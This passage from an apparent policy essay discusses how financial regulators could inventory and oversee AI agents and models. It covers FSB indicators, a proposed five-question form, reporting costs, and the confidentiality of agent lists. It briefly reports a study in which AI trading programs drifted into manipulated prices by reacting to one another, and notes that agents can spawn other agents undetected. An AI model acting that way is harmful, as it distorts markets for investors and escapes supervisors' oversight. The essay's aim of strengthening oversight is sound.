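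Criminals will not attach identifiers to their agents, and a firm that assembles its own agent from downloaded parts may not bother to. An agent can also start other agents, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge that there is no reliable way to detect this. They worry most about privacy. If an agent handles someone's email, shopping and banking, its log records much of that person's life. They suggest giving regulators totals by default, and identifiable records only for a compelling reason or for certain high-risk activities.

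The Financial Stability Board's report is more modest, and regulators could act on it sooner. A large majority of its 28 respondents already collected data on AI adoption, compared with 24% of authorities in the Cambridge survey. The board's members come mainly from large economies, which probably explains much of the difference. The report's suggested indicators include the number of financial firms that use each popular pre-trained model, the number of critical services that depend on one supplier, and how autonomous AI is in important markets.

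The Bank of England is studying the risk that AI agents at many firms react in the same way. Counting how many firms use each model would help with this risk. According to 凤凰网, a study from the Wharton business school simulated AI programs trading with one another and found that they could gradually arrive at manipulated prices without communicating, by repeatedly reacting to each other's moves. If a supervisor knew that forty firms used the same model for trading, it would at least know which firms to check for this behaviour.

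None of the board's indicators covers model versions, so they would still miss part of what an overseer of frontier models needs. They also depend on firms answering consistently, and the board found that some firms report a bought model they have adapted as third-party while others report it as their own. The board's recommendations do not bind any country.

### A short set of extra questions

No authority has proposed exactly the questions below. They are an inference from the gaps in existing forms, and the costs are rough guesses. An overseer could add them to a form it already uses, and ask them only about general-purpose models in critical functions or consequential decisions:

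1. Which model and version does the system run on, and who decides when that changes?
2. What is the most serious action it can take without a person's approval?
3. Which systems can it change, as opposed to only read?
4. Roughly how many tasks did it complete last month: tens, thousands or millions?
5. When did the answers to questions 1 to 3 last change?

A sixth question would cover the whole organisation: how many staff can use each general-purpose AI product, and which models does the product contain? Treasury could have answered in one line, and its 100 engineers would have appeared in the inventory without a separate entry for each use.

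Firms should be allowed to answer "don't know" to the first question. If sixty firms use the same claims software and can't name the model inside it, the regulator can ask the vendor once instead of pressing each firm for a guess.

The work would be manageable if firms had to answer only for important systems. Suppose a large bank has 500 AI systems and rates 7% of them as highly material, the overall share in the 2026 UK survey. It would have at most 35 entries, which would take up to 70 hours in the first round at two hours each. Later rounds would take less time because many answers would stay the same. A firm with ten systems would have one entry or none. If 200 firms averaged ten entries each, an analyst who spent ten minutes per entry would need about nine weeks to read them all. Short forms may also bring in more replies. One authority told the Financial Stability Board that its voluntary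 survey had a very high response rate because the questions were simple.

More frequent reporting would quickly add work. If the bank had to notify its supervisor of every new model version, and each system went through six versions in two years, it would send 210 notices, most of them about unimportant changes. It would make more sense for the bank to keep the versions and dates in its own list, ready for inspection, and to notify the supervisor within a month only when an important system became able to do something new without approval. If the bank let its invoice agent start paying suppliers in March, it would report the change by April instead of waiting for the next survey.

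The overseer would have to keep the individual answers secret, because thieves could use a list of the agents that can move money. Totals such as the number of firms using each model would be much safer to publish, as long as the groups were too large for anyone to identify individual firms.
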